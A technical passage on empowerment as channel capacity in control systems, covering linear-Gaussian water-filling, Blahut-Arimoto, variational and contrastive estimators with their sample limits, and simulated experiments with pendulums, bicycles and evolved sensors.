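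Their example has the same mechanism as the lamp, and the two measures give opposite results for it. The agent that keeps the lamp dark removes 1 bit of uncertainty but has a conditional mutual information of 0 bits. The agent that tosses a coin removes no uncertainty but has a conditional mutual information of 1 bit. Entropy reduction measures how well an agent keeps a system in the state someone wants, while conditional mutual information measures how much difference the choice of action makes.

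### Capacity of a linear system

For a linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, we can calculate the capacity by hand. Let the state be a single number with x' = ax + u. After two steps, a sensor reads the state with noise ε of variance v:

y = a²x_0 + a u_0 + u_1 + ε

The inputs have a limited total *power*, meaning that the average of u_0² + u_1² is at most P. The starting state x_0 is known, so a²x_0 shifts the reading by a known amount, and all the uncertainty comes from the signal a u_0 + u_1 and the noise.

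Among distributions with a given variance σ², the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log(2πeσ²). If the signal has variance S, the reading has variance S + v, and the mutual information is at most

½ log(2πe(S + v)) − ½ log(2πev) = ½ log(1 + S/v)

Gaussian inputs attain this limit. It remains to make S as large as possible, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality S can't exceed (a² + 1)P. The agent reaches that value by drawing one random number g and setting u_0 = ag and u_1 = g, so that both pushes work together. The capacity is therefore

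C = ½ log(1 + (a² + 1)P/v)

With P/v = 3, this is 1 bit for a = 0 and 2 bits for a = 2. When a = 0, the first push has no effect on the reading, so the agent puts all its power into the second. When a = 2, the effect of the first push has doubled by the time of the reading, so the agent puts four-fifths of its power into the first. The factor a² + 1 is the two-step Gramian of this system.

### Several directions

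When the state has several components, the agent must divide its power among them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives the general single-agent calculation, which uses a matrix F for the effect of every input on every component of the final state. A singular value decomposition splits F into independent directions, each with its own gain g_i. If the noise has variance v in every direction and the agent gives direction i a power of P_i, the capacity is the largest value of

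Σ_i ½ log(1 + g_i² P_i/v), where the P_i add up to P

The solution is *water-filling*, which allocates power like water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor's height in direction i is v/g_i², the total amount of water is P, and the depth of the water above each part of the floor is the power for that direction. The agent uses its strongest directions first and may give the weakest no power.

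For the cart after two pushes, the squared gains are the eigenvalues of the Gramian, 2.62 and 0.38. In the strong direction, position and velocity increase or decrease together. In the weak direction, one increases as the other decreases, so the agent has to push and then brake. The floors are at 0.38v and 2.62v. With P = 3v, the water rises to 3v, so the agent puts 2.62v into the strong direction and 0.38v into the weak one. This gives a capacity of log 3 = 1.58 bits, compared with 1.48 bits for an even split. With P = 2v, the water doesn't reach the higher floor, so the agent uses only the strong direction and gets 1.32 bits.

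A direction that fails Kalman's test has zero gain and an infinitely high floor. The rank counts the directions the agent can influence at all, while the capacity also depends on how strongly it can influence them. A system can therefore fail the rank test and still have a high capacity if the agent strongly influences one part of it.

### Why continuous states need a resolution

Without noise, the capacity of these systems would be infinite, because a push can be any real number and a perfect sensor would recover all of its infinitely many digits. We can avoid this by adding noise, as above, or by dividing the state space into cells of finite size. Touchette and Lloyd use cells in their 2004 paper and define controllability to an accuracy Δ, which means that for each target, some input brings the system within Δ of it.

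The choice of resolution can change which state scores higher. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation adds about 1 bit for every direction the agent can influence. Kalman's rank therefore mostly determines which state scores higher at very fine resolution, while the strongest gain does at coarse resolution. Suppose an agent can move one object with gain 4 in one state, and two objects with gain 2 each in another. With P/v = 1, the first state scores 2.04 bits and the second 1.58. With P/v = 100, the first scores 5.32 bits and the second 7.65.

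Units matter for the same reason. Equal noise in position and velocity means something different in metres than in centimetres, and nothing about the cart determines how to weigh precision in position against precision in velocity. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose dividing empowerment by the energy used. They warn that these ratios are comparable only if researchers state the noise or cell size, the horizon and what they count as energy use.

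### Unstable directions

In the system x' = ax + u, differences grow when a is greater than 1 and die away when it is between 0 and 1. Over n steps, the factor a² + 1 becomes 1 + a² + … + a^{2(n−1)}. With total power fixed at P = 3v, the capacities in bits are:

| a | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 2.48 |
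| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

With a = 2, the system doubles the effect of every earlier push at each step, so a tiny early push can produce a large difference later. The agent gains one bit per step without using any more power.

This advantage depends on the table's assumption that noise enters only at the final reading. If the sensor is perfect and fresh noise of variance v is added to the system at every step instead, the system amplifies the noise exactly as much as the pushes, and every entry in the table becomes 1 bit. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, therefore consider including observation noise essential when comparing states.

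Instability also makes a system harder to hold in place, because it amplifies any error in the controller's knowledge of the state. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that if small differences grow by a factor of 2^λ per step, and no available input makes them shrink, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep the state within a fixed range. Their 2004 paper simulates control of a chaotic system at four target points, where differences grow by factors of 1.19 to 1.73. With a sensor of limited precision, the controller kept the state within an interval only slightly wider than the theoretical minimum, which is the sensor's precision times the growth factor, but it did considerably worse than the minimum when the sensor noise was Gaussian.

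### Partial observation and long horizons

An agent may control a part of the state that its sensors don't register. If the cart's sensor reads only position, with P = 3v as before, the capacity is 0 bits after one step, 1 bit after two and 2 bits after three. With a velocity sensor, the capacity would be 1 bit after one step.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) solves the general case, with noise in both the system and the sensor and inputs that vary continuously. The paper assumes throughout that the starting state is known, although its formulas omit it. It uses the Gramian to find the directions and gains, and repeated water-filling to divide the power.

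They ask whether capacity keeps growing as the period of control gets longer. With a perfect sensor, they find that it approaches a finite limit both when every direction is stable and when every direction is unstable, which agrees with the constant 1 bit above. With an imperfect sensor, capacity eventually falls to zero, but only because their model lets sensor noise build up over the whole period. This wouldn't happen with a sensor that took a single reading at the end, with noise of fixed size.

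In a stable system, the effect of an input fades over time. With a = ½, the last three pushes account for 98% of the Gramian however long the sequence is. In simulations of three systems, the capacity peaked at a horizon that was shorter for systems that settled faster after an input. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby suggest that the dynamics can therefore indicate a natural horizon, which researchers otherwise have to choose themselves.

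### Where the starting state comes back in

In all these linear systems, the starting state only shifts the result by a known amount. The capacity is the same in every state, so an agent can't use it to judge which states are better. Differences in capacity between states come from nonlinear dynamics, where the effect of an action depends on the current state.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues handle this by linearising. From a given state, they follow the path that the system would take with no input. They then calculate how a small push at each moment would change the later states, by multiplying together the local rates of change along the path. This gives a matrix F for that starting state, and water-filling gives the capacity. (Their printed formula has the gains themselves where the channel they define requires the squares.)

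A pendulum shows how F varies. Gravity increases any displacement near the upright position and pulls the pendulum back near the bottom. For a pendulum one metre long, a small kick near the top changes the angle half a second later by 2.3 times as much as the same kick near the bottom. Capacity is therefore higher near the top, so an agent that seeks capacity swings the pendulum up. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues relate this to *Lyapunov exponents*, the long-run rates at which small differences grow. They define a version that counts only the differences an agent's own actions can create.

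The method assumes weak inputs. The stated reason is that this is the interesting case, because an agent with unlimited power could force any controllable system into any state. But the linear approximation holds only near the undisturbed path, so it would miss a wall or a new opening that the agent could reach only with a strong push.

Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, make a different objection, that the method estimates capacity from imaginary *probing* actions that vary around zero and then uses a separate rule to choose the action the agent takes. They centre the probing on a planned sequence of actions instead, and linearise around the path the plan would produce. Changing the average input to a fixed linear channel has no effect on the mutual information, but in a nonlinear system a different plan produces a different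 path, which changes F. Their controller searches for the plan with the highest capacity, takes its first action and plans again. It needs only the first derivatives of the dynamics, while the older rule also needs second derivatives because it follows the slope of the capacity.

The exact definition of empowerment already allows any average input, so the proposal partly restores what linearising around zero left out. Probing and acting remain partly separate, because the agent carries out the planned actions but the capacity still measures variations around the plan that the agent never tries.

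## How is the quantity computed?

Water-filling gives the capacity of linear systems with Gaussian noise. Most other environments have no such formula, so a program has to search for the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information. If the transition probabilities are known and there are few action sequences, the program can find these action probabilities to any accuracy with the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. Otherwise, it has to estimate the capacity from experience, and most estimates are lower bounds.

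### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

From here on, a stands for a whole sequence of n actions and s' for the state in which it ends. For a starting state s, the algorithm has five steps, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set it out:

1. Give all N sequences the same probability, p(a) = 1/N.
2. Compute the average distribution of results, p(s') = Σ_a p(a) p(s' | s, a).
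3. For each sequence, compute how far its own results depart from that average, D_a = D( p(s' | s, a) ‖ p(s') ).
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2^{D_a}, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the information, Σ_a p(a) D_a, has almost stopped rising.

Step 4 shifts probability towards sequences whose results differ most from the average over all sequences. In the dark lamp example, "push" lights the lamp half the time and "wait" changes nothing. If the agent uses both equally often, the lamp ends up lit a quarter of the time. The divergence is then 0.208 bits for push and 0.415 bits for wait, which average 0.311 bits. Step 4 gives push a weight of 0.5 × 2^0.208 = 0.577 and wait a weight of 0.5 × 2^0.415 = 0.667. Dividing by their sum, 1.244, lowers the probability of push from 0.5 to 0.464.

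| Round | Share of push | Divergence of push | Divergence of wait | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the optimum the two divergences are equal, so shifting probability from one action to the other can't increase the information. The table also shows how far a round's information could be from the capacity, because the capacity always lies between that information and the round's largest divergence. After two rounds, the capacity must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

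*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in a deterministic environment, the first update divides each sequence's probability by the number of sequences that end in the same state, and later updates change nothing. In the end cell of the corridor, the first update changes the probabilities of left, stay and right from 1/3 each to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which gives the full bit.

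Using all action sequences equally often, instead of searching for the best proportions, takes less computation but can miss most of an agent's control. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where many sequences lead to a state with no way out. From one of the other states, the 32 five-step sequences yield 0.19 bits if the agent uses them equally often and 1 bit if it uses them in the best proportions.

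### Too many sequences

With N_A actions there are N_A^n sequences of n steps, and the algorithm needs the distribution of resulting states for each one. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 30 billion over fifteen. The number of possible resulting states can grow just as fast. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2^400 possible states.

In a deterministic world, a program only has to count the reachable states. It can do this without listing the sequences, because the states reachable in n + 1 steps are the successors of those reachable in n. On the open grid, this takes 3,350 single moves to find the 221 cells within ten steps. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, compute their reward from reachable states in a deterministic grid world and use Blahut–Arimoto when moves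 can go astray. In the deterministic grid, the values differ between cells at one, three and five steps but are almost uniform at 32. They therefore add up the values for all horizons k, with a discount λ:

Σ_k λ^{k−1} E_k(s)

Each term has its own best action probabilities, whereas the capacity for a randomly timed state uses one set for all times. Both methods are exact but require known transition probabilities. With five actions, there are about 2 × 10²² sequences of 32 steps, so listing them all is infeasible when transitions are random.

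Continuous states make step 3 harder because it then involves an integral over all possible results. Jung and colleagues estimate this integral by *Monte Carlo* sampling. They draw random results from each sequence's distribution and calculate how likely every other sequence was to produce them. Time and memory therefore grow with the square of the number of sequences. With three actions and five steps, there are 243 sequences and 59,049 pairs, and the program evaluates every sampled result for each pair.

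Their agent can also learn the transition probabilities. It uses the moves observed so far to predict a bell curve for each component of the next state, and it chains these predictions over three or five steps. Only the centre of each curve is carried into the next prediction, which understates the uncertainty about the final state. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over such short horizons. Over longer horizons, it would tend to overstate the agent's control.

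If the dynamics are deterministic, adding a little noise keeps the capacity finite. *C-STEP* (2026), which defines empowerment for deterministic agents in continuous space, argues that the noise level changes every state's value by the same amount and so cannot affect which state has the highest value. That is accurate for small noise if the agent can move the state in every direction from every starting point. It fails in the earlier comparison of one strongly controlled object with two weakly controlled ones, where the ranking depended on the noise.

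With few states and actions, counting can replace a model. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares its learned estimator with one based on counts. The count-based estimator takes the probability of moving from s to s' under action a to be the share of times that a, taken in s, led to s'. It then calculates the mutual information from these probabilities without any maximisation, so the result is effective empowerment. Counts from few trials exaggerate control. Suppose two actions both lead to one of 100 states at random. If the agent tries each action once, the resulting states differ 99 times out of 100, and the estimate is then 1 bit of control when the true value is 0.

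### Keeping only some of the sequences

Most action sequences are redundant because many others lead to the same place. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv exploit this in *Impoverished Empowerment* by limiting how many sequences the agent may remember. Their program first computes empowerment over a few steps. It then groups sequences with similar results using the *information bottleneck*, a method that compresses one variable while preserving its information about another. It keeps the most typical sequence from each group.

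On a grid with walls and four moves, the agent had 64 three-step sequences and 16 possible end states. When it could keep 16 sequences, the best choice was one for each end state, which lost no control. When it could keep only 12, it dropped four end states that many sequences reached. With six steps and room for only four of 4,096 sequences, it kept ones whose end states no other sequence reached, though these end states could be close together. When each action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent instead chose end states further apart, so that a random action was less likely to make one sequence end where another would.

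The same selection makes longer plans possible. To build 15-step sequences, the program searches five steps ahead and keeps 16 sequences, then twice extends each one by five steps and selects 16 again. It examines 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion (4^15). But 16 sequences can carry at most 4 bits, while an agent with four moves on an open grid can reach 256 cells in 15 steps, which is 8 bits. Anthony and colleagues accept this loss and use the procedure to find useful sequences, no longer to score states.

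### Guessing the action from its result

An agent in an unfamiliar world has neither a list of results nor their probabilities. It has only a record of where it started, what it did and where it ended up. To use this record, we can write mutual information in terms of the uncertainty about the actions:

I_π(A; S' | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S', s) = E[ log p(a | s, s') − log π(a | s) ]

E[ ] averages over what happens when the agent follows its policy π from s. The agent knows π, so the only unknown is p(a | s, s'), the probability that it took actions a given that it went from s to s'. An *inverse model*, q(a | s, s'), estimates this probability. It is usually a neural network trained to predict the actions from the start and end states.

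We can substitute q for p if we also account for the difference, which Belikov derives for a single action:

I_π(A; S' | s) = E[ log q(a | s, s') − log π(a | s) ] + E[ D( p(a | s, s') ‖ q(a | s, s') ) ]

The last term is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. Dropping it gives a *variational lower bound*, meaning a lower bound that we can tighten by adjusting q:

I_π(A; S' | s) ≥ E[ log q(a | s, s') − log π(a | s) ]

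This bound can fall below empowerment for two reasons. The divergence we dropped is positive unless the inverse model is exact, and I_π is less than the capacity unless the policy chooses actions with the probabilities that maximize the mutual information.

The lamp example shows both gaps. Suppose the agent pushes half the time. If the lamp lights, the agent certainly pushed. If it stays dark, the agent pushed with probability 1/3. A crude inverse model that assigns probability 1/2 in the second case gives a bound of 0.25 bits, which is 0.072 bits below the maximum of 0.322. The imperfect model accounts for 0.061 bits of this difference and the policy for the other 0.011. A better inverse model can close only the first gap. Closing the second requires changing how often the agent pushes, and the inverse model must then change too. If the agent pushes 40% of the time, for example, a dark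 lamp means that it pushed with probability 1/4.

The inequality holds for averages over experience not used in training. But a network that has memorised its training examples can give an estimate above the true value on those examples.

A *forward model* predicts the result from the action and uses the other form of mutual information, H(S' | s) − H(S' | A, s). Belikov considers it harder to learn because there are usually many more possible next states than actions that could explain a given move. In the middle of a grid with four moves, four next cells are possible, but only one action explains each. A simple network that predicts one bell curve would centre it between the four cells, where the agent never goes. If separate models estimate the two entropies, their errors can make the difference too high or too low, so the result isn't a bound. However, a forward model stays valid when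 the policy changes.

### From one action to a sequence

The derivation also holds if a is a whole sequence, but a network can't give a separate probability for each of millions of sequences. The inverse model of Mohamed and Rezende therefore guesses one action at a time:

q(a_0, …, a_{n−1} | s, s') = q(a_0 | s, s') × Π_{t=1}^{n−1} q(a_t | a_{t−1}, s, s')

With five actions and five steps, the program computes five action probabilities at each step instead of the probabilities of all 3,125 action sequences at once, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon. The program never needs to evaluate the transition probabilities, because each action the agent takes in the world produces a sample from them.

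Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the inverse model learns from recorded sequences. In the second, the policy over sequences moves towards those that are easy to recognise from their results:

π_new(a | s) ∝ 2^{E[log q(a | s, s')]}

Here the average is over the results of the sequence a. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in another form. With a perfect inverse model, the exponent equals log π(a | s) + D_a, so the update multiplies each old probability by 2^{D_a}, exactly as in step 4. For the lamp, it again gives push a share of 0.464. (Mohamed and Rezende add a constant that limits how random the policy can become, and the match is exact when that constant is 1.)

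Making the new probabilities sum to 1 would require a total over all sequences. A second network avoids this by learning the policy together with a number for each state, from which the program computes the empowerment estimate. This number comes from fitting a curve, so it can be too high or too low, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

They compared the estimates with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states, using only images of 20 by 20 pixels and a horizon of five. The maps of high and low empowerment matched. In a world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and R², the share of variation explained, was 0.90. These figures suggest that the method ranked the cells correctly but was somewhat off in level or scale, which matters little to an agent that only has to decide where to go. This method is called VIM in the tests of SEE.

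### Picking the true action out of a line-up

A *contrastive* estimator learns to recognise the true action among decoys instead of giving a probability to every possibility. The program takes a result s', the sequence a_1 that led to it, and K − 1 decoys that the same policy could have produced. A network gives each pair a score f(a, s'), and training raises the value of

E[ log ( 2^{f(a_1, s')} / ( (1/K) Σ_{j=1}^{K} 2^{f(a_j, s')} ) ) ]

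This is also a lower bound on mutual information, known as *InfoNCE*. However, the sum in the denominator includes the true sequence, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log K. With K = 128, for example, the estimate is at most 7 bits, even if the true mutual information is higher.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested this on pairs of random vectors whose mutual information they could calculate. Each estimator trained on batches of 128 samples, with its settings tuned to come as close as possible to the correct answer. Their results, converted to bits, were:

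| True value | Contrastive | Donsker–Varadhan bound | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 89.4 | 150.3 |

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is another lower bound that networks can maximise. It can rise above 7 bits, but McAllester and Stratos found it highly unstable. The estimate in the last column is one estimated entropy minus another. It worked best here, but it is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

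They also proved a limit for every estimator that is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, not to exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. Given N samples, such an estimator will almost always return less than 2 log N + 7.2 bits. This limit is about 47 bits for a million samples, and raising it to 100 bits would take around 90 trillion. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes, from a related theorem, that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

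The reason resembles the birthday problem. If N samples are all different, the source might have infinitely many values or only a few times N², since even then repeats would be unlikely. The smaller source has an entropy of only about 2 log N. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a cautious estimate can't be much higher than that.

For empowerment, saturation is worse than a low estimate because it removes the differences between states. If one state offers 8 bits and another 12, an estimator with a ceiling of 7 bits can't show which is better. On the open grid, final-state empowerment exceeds 7 bits at eight steps. Control over the whole trajectory exceeds 7 bits at four steps, and at 21 steps it exceeds the 47 bits that a million samples can support. Long horizons are therefore a much greater problem for the trajectory measure, or for worlds with many separately controllable parts,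 than for one agent's final position.

The general limit applies when nothing is known about the distribution, but an agent knows its own policy. It can therefore calculate H(A | s) exactly and needs to estimate only how well the inverse model predicts its actions on average. Suppose an agent sets 100 switches at random and an inverse model infers all their settings correctly from the final state. If the model never assigns any combination a probability below 2^−200, 10,000 fresh trials are enough to certify a lower bound of 96 bits, using a standard confidence interval that McAllester and Stratos give for such averages. The general limit for 10,000 samples is about 34 bits. The remaining difficulty is learning a good inverse model.

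SEE, the skill-learning method of Ji and colleagues, uses InfoNCE with skill codes in place of action sequences. The agent draws its codes from a known distribution, so it can draw more as decoys without taking more actions in the environment. More decoys raise the largest value the estimate can reach but also take more computation.

### Estimating without a simulator

Finding the best set of skills means comparing many candidate sets, and each comparison needs new samples. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that Skillset Empowerment, a leading earlier method, may have to evaluate thousands of policies that each differ from the current one in a single network parameter. Trying them all in the real world would take too long, so the method needs a simulator, which is hard to learn when observations are large and random.

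LatentGCE, the other older method in the tests of SEE, uses a simpler model that predicts results in a compressed form. But Ji and colleagues point out that it needs data covering the possible action sequences where empowerment is high, a requirement that gets harder to meet as the number of dimensions grows.

Levy and colleagues also predict a compressed result, a short list of numbers Y, directly from the action sequence. They score a set of skills by

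I(Z; Y) − E[ D( p(y | s, a) ‖ r(y | s, s') ) ]

where Z is the skill code and r is a second model that predicts Y from the state actually reached. The first term measures how many different things the agent does. The second subtracts differences that have no effect on where it ends up.

In the end cell of the corridor, suppose the three actions are equally likely and the model gives each its own value of Y. The first term is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Left and stay both end in cell 1, where r can only split its probability evenly between their two values of Y, so 1 bit is subtracted whenever either action is taken. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the score is 1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits, the correct mutual information for that policy. In general, the score can't exceed I(Z; S' | s), because the information Y adds about the skill beyond the final state is at most the amount subtracted.

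Most of the data then comes from the compressed model, and most of the real transitions come from stored experience. Levy and colleagues report that their method learned sets of skills about as large as those Skillset Empowerment learned with a simulator, including in tasks with images and highly random outcomes, and that it outperformed other model-based methods.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it computes | How it errs |
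|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reachable states (Schneider and colleagues) | Known, deterministic transitions | Open-loop capacity | Exact; ignores reliability if there is chance |
| Blahut–Arimoto | All transition probabilities and all sequences | Open-loop capacity | Slightly low until it converges |
| The same with sampled results (Jung and colleagues) | A known or learned model, few sequences | Open-loop capacity in continuous worlds | Either way; high if the model understates chance |
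| A limited set of sequences (Anthony and colleagues) | A model for short searches | A few useful sequences | Low, if used as a value |
| Linearising and water-filling (Chung and colleagues; *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*) | Derivatives of the dynamics, noise and power levels | Open-loop capacity near one path | Either way; misses distant walls and openings |
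| Inverse model (Belikov; Mohamed and Rezende) | Experience and a known policy | One-step information under the policy; open-loop capacity for sequences | Low on fresh data; either way if a fitted number replaces the bound |
| Contrastive classifier (Ji and colleagues) | Experience and decoys | Closed-loop effective empowerment | Low, and never above log K |
| Compressed prediction (Levy and colleagues) | Stored experience and a compressed model | Capacity from skills to final states | Low if the stored data match the skills |

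## What do agents do when they seek states with more control?

An agent that seeks empowerment usually looks just one move ahead. It computes the n-step empowerment of each state it could reach with its next action, takes the action with the highest expected value, and repeats the calculation from wherever it ends up:

a*(s) = argmax_a Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) E_n(s')

In the corridor with a horizon of two steps, an agent in cell 2 can go to cell 1 (1.58 bits), stay where it is (2 bits) or go to cell 3 (2.32 bits). It goes to cell 3 and stays there for good.

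Schneider and colleagues distinguish the *capacity-achieving* policy, the action probabilities that give a state its score, from the *capacity-maximizing* policy, the rule the agent follows to seek high scores. The capacity-achieving policy would spread the corridor agent over all five cells, while the capacity-maximizing policy keeps it in one.

### Settling in a small room

The one-move rule is *greedy*, meaning that an agent following it never accepts a lower value now for a higher one later. Tiomkin and colleagues note that the rule leads to a local maximum, a state with a higher value than its neighbours but perhaps a lower value than states further away.

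Suppose an agent that can stay put or move in four directions starts in a room of three by three cells. A passage one cell wide and five cells long leads from the middle of one wall to a large open hall. With a horizon of two steps, the agent can reach 10 cells from the centre of the room, giving a value of 3.32 bits. One step towards the passage, the value falls to 3.17 bits, and halfway along the passage it is 2.32 bits. In the hall the value reaches 3.70 bits, but the agent never gets there because the first step towards it lowers the value.

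An agent that maximised its total empowerment over many steps, as in reinforcement learning, could cross the passage. It would make up the empowerment it lost after 11 steps in the hall, but it would then have no reason to move around there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* proposes that an agent instead maximise the variety of actions and states along the path it actually takes, which gives it a reason to keep moving.

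Most evidence about agents that seek empowerment comes from small simulated worlds, such as grids and pendulums. The largest tests described so far are SEE's, which use a survival game and a simulated robot with 42 state variables. Designers always chose the sensors, the horizon and the noise level, and in most cases they also supplied the equations of motion. Some of the results depend heavily on those choices.

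### Evolved sensors and movements

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that an agent can gain empowerment by moving to a better place or by changing its body. Their first experiments changed the body. A source at the centre of an unlimited grid emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions in the 21-by-21-cell square around it, and reported only which detector picked up the strongest signal.

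An evolutionary algorithm started with random layouts, added and removed detectors, and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment, less a tiny penalty for each detector. It ran for 1,000 generations, at least ten times for each of six starting places. In a second experiment, the sensor had 16 fixed detectors and the agent's movements evolved instead. The agent could have up to ten different jumps, each covering at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The best results, in bits, were:

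| Cells east and north of the source | Evolved sensor | Evolved movements |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| 10, 10 | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| 20, 0 | 3.25 | 2.81 |
| 20, 10 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| 20, 20 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

When the agent was near the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that registered its displacement from the source, but farther away they formed an arc that registered only the direction of that displacement. Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 at every distance up to 20 cells and found that the best layout switched from cluster to arc at about 12 cells. The detectors could lie at most 10 cells from the agent horizontally or vertically, so the switch would probably happen at a greater distance if they could be placed in a larger square.

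The limits the experimenters set also explain the highest scores. A sensor can carry at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if it has 20 possible readings, and 4 bits if it has 16. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from all six places, using only four different jumps. Many different sets of jumps did equally well, but the sensor layouts far from the source were almost the same every time.

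### A pole on a cart and a robot dog

The 2008 paper also tested an agent that acts on its empowerment. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The program had the equations of motion and scored each state by the agent's control over the pole's angle after ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, with the angle sorted into 101 bins. It averaged the effects of each sequence of pushes over 625 slightly different starts so that the score didn't depend on one exact starting point.

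The agent balanced the pole under the greedy rule, although nobody had given it that task. If a motionless pole leans too far, no sequence of pushes can affect where it ends up, so empowerment is zero. The upright position scores much higher, though some states in which the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical score up to 0.07 bits more. The agent can't reach those states by its own pushes or stay in them, so it balances the pole instead.

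The choice of sensor probably mattered a lot. The pole has only a tenth of the cart's mass and hardly affects where the cart goes, so if the sensor had reported the cart's position instead of the pole's angle, the agent would have had little reason to keep the pole upright.

The same paper used a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog. It lay on a desk and tilted its head every two seconds to an angle chosen at random rather than by empowerment, while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The experimenters occasionally put a book there for 100 actions. After 1,000 actions, they searched for the two-state context automaton that raised the robot's empowerment most.

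Without any context, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on how finely Klyubin and colleagues divided the head angles and distances. When the context was whether the book was present, the range was 0.61 to 2.15 bits, and with the best automata it was 0.56 to 2.15. Whenever the book made a clear difference, the search tended to find an automaton that raised empowerment nearly as much as knowing directly whether the book was present. The automaton in effect detected the book from the robot's own actions and readings alone. The two-second wait made this easier by ensuring that each reading depended only on the latest action.

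### A pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast

Jung and colleagues extended the greedy rule to three standard control problems with continuous states. They supplied the equations of motion and added a little artificial noise.

| Task | Choices at each step | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly | Five torques | 3 actions | Swung it back and forth until it was upright, then balanced it |
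| Bicycle moving at 10 km/h | Lean or steer to either side, or do nothing | 3 actions | Stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions |
| Acrobot, a two-part gymnast on a bar that can bend only at the hips | Full torque either way, or a "balance" action | 5 actions | Swung up into a handstand and held it |

For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues also computed the best policy for an agent whose goal was to bring the pole upright as fast as possible. The empowerment agent behaved almost identically, although it looked only a few actions ahead and had no goal. Many of the bicycle's failures began in positions from which recovery was impossible. One other failure came from estimating empowerment with too few samples, and it disappeared when they took more.

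These results depended on the designers' choices as well as the equations. For each task, Jung and colleagues informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, so their idea of good behaviour helped to set the horizon. In the bicycle task, they treated a fall as permanent, so a fallen bicycle had zero empowerment and the agent had a reason to avoid falling. In the acrobot task, holding a handstand needed finer torques than the two extremes, so the agent also had a "balance" action, which came from a conventional controller designed for the handstand. That controller works only very close to the handstand, so the agent still had to find its own way up.

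Jung and colleagues then removed the pendulum's equations, so the agent had to learn them from experience. It gave extra credit to actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. They compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores unfamiliar states thoroughly while learning to minimise a given cost. The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps, while RMAX took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states. After learning, the empowerment agent did somewhat worse on the cost that RMAX minimises, with about 78 compared with RMAX's 56.

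Empowerment alone doesn't explain the difference in speed. The empowerment agent's model could generalise from one state to similar ones, while RMAX learned about each cell of a grid separately. RMAX also had few clues about where to find low cost, because the cost was the same almost everywhere except near the upright position.

Jung and colleagues think the greedy rule works in these tasks because the agent has to keep a system "alive" and because the dynamics are smooth, so nearby values already point towards the best state. They also say that an agent that seeks empowerment won't hold a pendulum at a slanted angle chosen by its designer, and that it may miss a "gateway", a place that opens up new possibilities, if the gateway lies beyond its horizon.

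One example of a gateway comes from a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. With a horizon of three actions, the taxi's empowerment rises near a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up changes the state in a new way. The third action has to be the pick-up, so the passenger affects empowerment only within two cells. Empowerment also rises near the destination of a passenger already in the car, partly because an artificial reset rule in the simulation moves the taxi back to the centre after each delivery.

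### Pendulums without a hand-made balance action

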